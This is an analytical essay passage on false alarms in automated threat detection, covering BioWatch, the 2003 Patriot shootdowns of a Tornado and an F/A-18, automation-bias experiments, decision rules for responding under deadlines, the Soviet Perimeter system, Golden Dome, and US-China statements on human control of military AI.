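BioWatch still runs, but the office that managed it, the DHS Office of Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction, no longer exists. The Trump administration proposed dissolving it in 2025, and Congress did so in the 2026 spending law. The Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026) lists $84 million for a "Biological Support Program" among the activities moved to the federal emergency agency, FEMA. That is close to BioWatch's earlier budget, so it probably pays for the network. In *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, Coyle (2026) expected the loss of a dedicated assistant secretary to reduce the influence of this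 work within the department. For 2027, the administration has proposed moving the work again, to the cybersecurity agency CISA, and would continue to fund BioWatch, according to AFCEA, a military communications association.

The system still monitors more than 30 cities for a handful of agents. Mauroni (2026), in *Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?*, quotes a *New York Times* article from November 2026 which said that the government had never significantly updated the system and had cancelled better detectors for lack of money. Lack of money is at most part of the reason for Generation 3's cancellation, given its test failures. Mauroni, a long-time observer of American biodefence, thinks the article gave too much weight to air samplers. He suggests that an obviously flawed programme has lasted because nobody wants to be the person who closed it if an attack follows.

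DHS is now considering much broader detection. In September 2026 its science directorate announced plans for large investments, including new test sites (Wilkinson, 2026, *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities*). It is also running a nearly $1 million prize contest for AI algorithms that search all the DNA in an environmental sample for known, new and unknown threats. Newsroom America's *DHS S&T Names Eight Finalists* (2026) explains that the department wants to stop depending on lists of target organisms because someone could now design a pathogen that is on no list.

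That would address a weakness of BioWatch, which can miss any agent it does not test for, but it would also make natural bacteria harder to rule out. The tularemia tests looked for only a few stretches of DNA and still reacted to a relative of the bacterium that nobody had surveyed. An algorithm that looks for anything unfamiliar could flag any microbe that scientists have not yet described. To keep false alarms rare, its developers would need a thorough record of what is normally in each city's air in each season, and a Lawrence Livermore scientist told GAO in 2015 that DHS had invested little in collecting one.

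## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and AI in automatic response

Officials can discuss a BioWatch alarm before they act on it, but a Patriot air-defence crew may have only a minute between a computer's label and a launch. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard, after the system had labelled both aircraft as enemy missiles. As in a false nuclear-test alarm, a classifier labelled something harmless as an attack, although friendly aircraft are not natural events.

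### The loss of the Tornado

Patriot's computers classify the objects its radar tracks and show the crew the results as icons on a screen (MIT Technology Review, 2005). In Iraq, the batteries' job was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, they had no general air-defence role but could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

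At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend. The screen at one Patriot battery showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery's crew. According to *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF inquiry, the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

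Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because of its flight path and its failure to identify itself. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a descending Tornado met them. The RAF board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The battery also sent the Tornado a coded radio challenge, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), and got no reply. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning. The battery couldn't try the simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded it. A power failure might have prevented a reply to that code too, but the board still thought the missing code had made the accident more likely.

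The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air traffic. They fired, following their training and rules of engagement. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

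US Central Command mainly blamed the Tornado's transponder. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the command's investigators concluded the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed the existing rules. That is compatible with the British findings but leaves out the most useful part, which is why a transponder failure led to the loss of the aircraft. Transponders fail in every war, but the criteria, the missing codes, the poor communications and the firing doctrine had all left the Patriot crew dependent on this one.

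### The loss of the F/A-18

On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18 as he flew back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. Two batteries had identified the jet as an incoming Iraqi missile, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. Military investigators also found that soldiers had violated launch procedures, but the official summary did not explain the misidentification. Central Command took more than 20 months to release the summary, according to *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004).

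The two batteries used the same kind of radar and software, so they could easily make the same mistake, like one seismic classifier applied at several stations. Their agreement on a label may therefore have looked like stronger confirmation than it was. An embedded reporter cited in The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) said crews had seen spurious ballistic-missile tracks during the war.

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, gives a fuller account of the F/A-18 shootdown in *Army of None* (2018). He describes a false missile track, similar to the false events that seismic software builds from unrelated signals. The commander ordered the launchers made ready but did not order them to fire. Because the battery was in automatic mode, it began the engagement once the launchers were ready. If this account is right, the battery fired on the F/A-18 without anyone quite deciding that it should,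 whereas a person decided to fire on the Tornado. The official summary is too brief to confirm this.

### Two wrong targets in 11 engagements

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counted 11 engagements by American Patriot units during the invasion. Nine were against real ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent were mistakes. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, called the rate unacceptable.

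The two errors were rare relative to the number of flights. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in 30 days, so Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 or so flights. Each flight could pass several of the 60 or so batteries, and the Defense Science Board put the number of possible encounters in the millions. The false-alarm rate per encounter may therefore have been one in a million or lower. Yet almost a fifth of the engagements were wrong, because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

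Given that ratio, the Tornado's silence was also weak evidence that it was a missile. Suppose a missile never answers an IFF challenge and 5 per cent of friendly aircraft also fail to answer. Silence then cuts the odds in favour of a friendly aircraft from 4,000:1 to 200:1. For the two to be equally likely, a missile would have to be 200 times as likely as a friendly aircraft to fly the observed path. The real failure rate is not public, but the board wrote that the encrypted IFF system had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises.

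Nobody knew the ratio of 4,000 to one in advance. Commanders feared chemical warheads and had to prepare for more missiles than Iraq fired. Patriot also did its main job well. The board judged eight of its nine ballistic-missile engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. But after the first days of the war, it was clear that friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. The board found that the system's "largely automatic" operating protocol, which suited heavy missile attacks, was a poor match for these conditions.

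### Automation bias

Hawley traced the crews' automation bias, their readiness to accept the computer's output when they should have questioned it, to decisions made long before the war. Operational tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training never covered this. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 had also encouraged a culture of "trusting the system without question".

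Crews practised fixed routines more than judgement. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of their skills in keeping track of the aircraft around them had faded. Hawley warned against blaming the operators too much, since they had mostly done what the Army taught them.

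His explanation is plausible, but he worked backwards from two accidents and had no comparison group of crews with different training. The Tornado shootdown is also an imperfect example of automation bias, because the crew's screen showed a missile, the IFF challenge had failed and they had no other picture of the sky. A more sceptical crew would have had a reason to wait, but little evidence for overruling the computer.

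Experiments can separate trust in the machine from a lack of information. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked volunteers to imagine that they were operating an armed drone. The volunteers saw a rapid series of images, each with a symbol for an enemy or a civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteer had to remember the symbol and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and the volunteer could change the decision.

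The robot's answers contained no information, so the best policy was to ignore them. Yet when its answer differed from a volunteer's, the volunteer reversed the identification more than half of the time in one experiment and about two-thirds of the time in another. The volunteers' accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to only slightly better than chance. They were not soldiers, and deferring to a machine is reasonable if you are unsure and believe that it had more information than you did. But a Patriot crew also has good reasons to believe that the computer has more information, which makes its rare errors hard to catch.

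*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a task closer to air defence. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice attributed to a person or an AI system, and could then change their answers. People who knew least about AI tended slightly to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course on AI could make them more likely to over-rely on it.

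### When an alarm justifies a response

An operator who doubts a label still has to decide what to do. O'Neill's rule for accusations, which Koermer and colleagues applied to labels, also applies to weapons. Let p be the probability that an attack is real, W the loss from a wrong response and M the loss from a missed attack. In the simplest case, a correct response causes no loss and prevents all the harm from the attack.

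Responding then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W and doing nothing one of p × M, so responding is better when

p > W / (W + M)

The table applies the rule to the alarms in the Vienna example, where the classifier mislabelled one earthquake in 1,000 and a second check dismissed 99 per cent of the false alarms.

| Situation | Chance that an alarm is genuine | A response is justified if a missed attack costs more than |
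|---|---|---|
| One test a year | 1 in 11 | 10 times a wrong response |
| One test a decade | 1 in 101 | 100 times a wrong response |
| One test a year, after a second check | 10 in 11 | a tenth of a wrong response |
| One test a decade, after a second check | 1 in 2 | the same as a wrong response |

The same alarm can therefore justify a request for more data but not a military strike, so whether a classifier is accurate enough depends on the action being considered.

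A classifier's score can serve as p only if it is calibrated for the real base rate.

Most responses also prevent only part of the harm. If a response prevents a share e of it, the rule becomes

p > W / (W + e × M)

Suppose a wrong response and a missed attack do equal harm. An interceptor that prevents 80 per cent of the harm from an attack is worth firing when an attack is more than 56 per cent likely. Retaliation after a nuclear attack prevents much less, because the warheads have already landed. As the share of harm prevented approaches zero, the required probability approaches 100 per cent. A government may still threaten retaliation beforehand to deter an attack, but deterrence does not lower the standard of proof for carrying out the threat.

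Nine of Patriot's 11 engagements were against real missiles. Taken together, the engagements pass the test if a missed missile would have done more than two-ninths as much harm as shooting down a friendly aircraft, which seems likely for a missile aimed at troops. But each label needs its own probability of being correct, because the combined figure hides a difference between them. Nine of the ten engagements of supposed ballistic missiles were against real ones, while the only engagement of a supposed anti-radiation missile killed two British airmen. One case cannot establish an error rate, but it supports the RAF board's view that the anti-radiation criteria were too broad for Iraq.

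### How a deadline changes the costs

The simple rule leaves out waiting, which is often the best choice. Suppose a short wait would show for certain whether an attack is real, and let D be the extra harm that the delay causes if it is. Waiting then has an expected cost of p × D. Firing at once is better only if (1 − p) × W is smaller than that, which means

p > W / (W + D)

The next table uses a wrong response that costs 10 units and a missed attack that costs 90.

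| Extra harm from waiting (D) | Fire at once only if an attack is more likely than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 91% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 90 | 10% |

In the last row, waiting means missing the attack altogether, so the rule is the same as the one without waiting. An operator who thinks an attack is 60 per cent likely should wait in the first row and fire in the other two. The evidence and the harm from a mistake are the same in all three rows, so the difference comes from the deadline alone.

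A deadline therefore endangers innocent targets because it lowers the probability of attack needed to justify firing and leaves no time for the second check, which could have raised the probability that an alarm is real from 1 in 11 to 10 in 11. In practice, waiting helps less than in this example because it rarely settles the question completely, but it would probably have saved the Tornado.

Some of the time pressure comes from choices made long before an alarm. Patriot crews learned to engage early, which left them less time to decide than the missile's flight allowed. Better shelters and nuclear forces that can survive a first strike can reduce the harm from a late decision. Commanders can also reduce the need for a decision. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors, so that a friendly aircraft with a failed transponder would at least be where crews expected friendly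 aircraft.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union tried to remove the deadline for nuclear retaliation with a system called Perimeter, which was meant to get a launch order to Soviet missiles even if an attack had killed the leaders or cut them off. Western writers often call it the "Dead Hand" and describe it as a machine that could start a nuclear war by itself, but the evidence for that is contradictory.

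The command rocket is the best-documented part of Perimeter. Yuzhnoye, the Ukrainian design bureau that developed it, has described it in published histories. The rocket carried a radio transmitter instead of a warhead and could send launch orders to other missiles as it flew over the country. Flight tests began in 1979, and it entered service in 1985. In 2011 Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, told a newspaper that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. He had an interest in making Russia's deterrent sound reliable, so his statement is better evidence that the system existed than that it worked.

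The rest comes mostly from former insiders. Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on nuclear command systems, described Perimeter to David Hoffman for *The Dead Hand* (2009). In his account, a small group of officers deep underground would decide whether to launch the command rockets once three conditions were met: the leadership had activated the system in a crisis, a command bunker had lost contact with the leadership, and sensors had registered nuclear explosions. The sensors reportedly measured seismic shaking, light and radiation.

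Other insiders disagreed about whether a launch required those officers. In interviews for a Pentagon study, *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a retired general described a system that could launch missiles automatically once someone had switched it on. A missile designer said that engineers had worked on an automatic version but that the military leadership had rejected it. Yarynich's account is more detailed and agrees with the designer's, but no published Soviet document settles the question.

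Perimeter's seismic sensors had an easier task than the test-ban network, because a nuclear attack would produce many large explosions near the surface that nobody was trying to hide. But a great earthquake could shake the sensors and also cut a bunker's communications, so one natural cause could meet two of the three conditions. An earthquake would not produce a nuclear flash or radiation, so the risk of a false alarm depends on whether all the sensor types had to agree. The public accounts do not include the rule for combining the sensors or any measured false-alarm rate.

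Yarynich argued that Perimeter made a mistaken launch less likely because a leader who received an uncertain warning could wait, knowing that retaliation would still be possible if the attack was real. In terms of the deadline rule, the system reduced D. His argument is a good one for forces and communications that can survive an attack, but a weaker one for sensors used to infer an attack after contact is lost. The officers in the bunker would have had nobody to call, like the Patriot crew in Kuwait, and far more would have been at stake.

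### The case for automatic response

The strongest reason to automate is that some attacks happen too fast for people to respond. A missile travelling one kilometre per second covers 20 km in 20 seconds. If 30 missiles arrive within a minute and an operator needs ten seconds to examine each, the operator can examine only six. Requiring human approval for every shot would then let most of the missiles through. The Defense Science Board called for more operator control but accepted that defending against heavy missile attacks would require an automatic design.

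This problem is central to Golden Dome, the missile shield the United States is building with sensors and interceptors in space. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), who support the programme, argue in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* that its software will have to separate warheads from decoys and assign interceptors within seconds, without a human deciding on each shot.

The cost rule supports automatic fire in some settings. An interceptor that destroys a decoy in space wastes money and may leave a gap in the defence, but it doesn't kill anyone. A wrong shot in crowded airspace can kill an aircrew or bring down an airliner. Automatic fire is therefore easiest to defend where almost all the objects in view are weapons and a mistake does little harm, and neither condition held over Kuwait in March 2003.

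People can also make the important decisions before an attack starts, by choosing where automatic fire is allowed, what a target has to look like and when the permission ends. But these choices depend on forecasts about the threat, and Patriot's designers and commanders forecast badly. If no operator could intervene, the system would keep applying the wrong settings until someone noticed the damage.

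General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, has suggested varying the level of automation. He said in September 2026 that control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become more automatic as the threat accelerated. This would avoid the problem of 2003, when crews used a protocol suited to heavy attacks during very light ones. But it has a weakness if the same sensors both identify targets and show how heavy the attack is. One night in 1979, a training tape made American screens show a large Soviet missile attack. Such a system could have moved towards automatic fire because the false alarm was so large, so the decision to reduce human control needs evidence from a separate source.

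Keeping a person in the process is not enough either. An operator with one minute, one icon on a screen and training that rewards speed will usually approve what the computer proposes. To catch the computer's mistakes, the operator needs information that the classifier did not use, practice with false alarms and permission to wait. Checking also takes time. If an attack leaves no time for it, it is more honest to call the system automatic and judge its error rate on that basis.

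### AI in warning and air defence in late 2026

The United States is seeking more AI for these tasks. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reports that the Pentagon wants software that can identify threats amid the confusion of missile defence. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior officers also expect AI to speed up decisions in Golden Dome's command system.

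Counter-drone weapons already have to make such distinctions every day. On 26 February 2026 the US military used a laser to shoot down a US Customs and Border Protection drone near Fort Hancock, Texas. Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) quotes a joint statement in which three agencies, including Customs and Border Protection, called the drone "seemingly threatening".

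Senator Maria Cantwell wrote in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) that this happened because the border agency had not told the military it was flying drones nearby. Nobody has publicly blamed an AI classifier. As with the Tornado, the people who fired lacked information that sensors could not easily provide, because a friendly drone and a smuggler's drone can look much the same. A shared flight schedule would have helped, but a better classifier might not have.

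Real targets are far more common at the southern border than in missile warning. Officials counted more than 27,000 drones within 500 metres of the border in the last six months of 2024, or almost 150 a day, and criminal groups routinely fly drones there. A mistake usually destroys only a machine, which makes a quick response easier to justify. But a laser can endanger aircraft, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) closed nearby airspace after the Fort Hancock shot. The military and the FAA then agreed to safety tests in New Mexico, according to *Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico* (Ding, 2026).

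By September the laser was in regular use. CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75%* (2026) reports that it had brought down 11 drones in the Rio Grande Valley in less than two weeks. The 75 per cent drop in drone activity is the military's own figure and covers a very short period. Neither number shows how many of the 11 drones were hostile, so they can't be used to calculate how often the shots were mistaken.

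### What the United States and China said about human control

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed military AI more broadly in Shenzhen. On 20 November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed their understanding that military AI decisions should involve humans among the main achievements of Trump's trip (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

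*Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Bessent telling CNBC that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that advanced AI makes, but also that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The first wording would cover the launch of a single air-defence missile, but the second might not, because one launch in self-defence is hardly a major military action unless the missile hits the wrong aircraft.

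*The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026) reports that China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". That wording is broader than Bessent's but no more precise. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement Bessent described. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work in practice, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

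The details of human involvement matter because it can mean very little. The soldiers who fired on the Tornado took part in the decision, but they had a minute to make it, their display showed the wrong icon, and they could not see the wider airspace. An agreement that requires only a person's approval would have allowed that launch.
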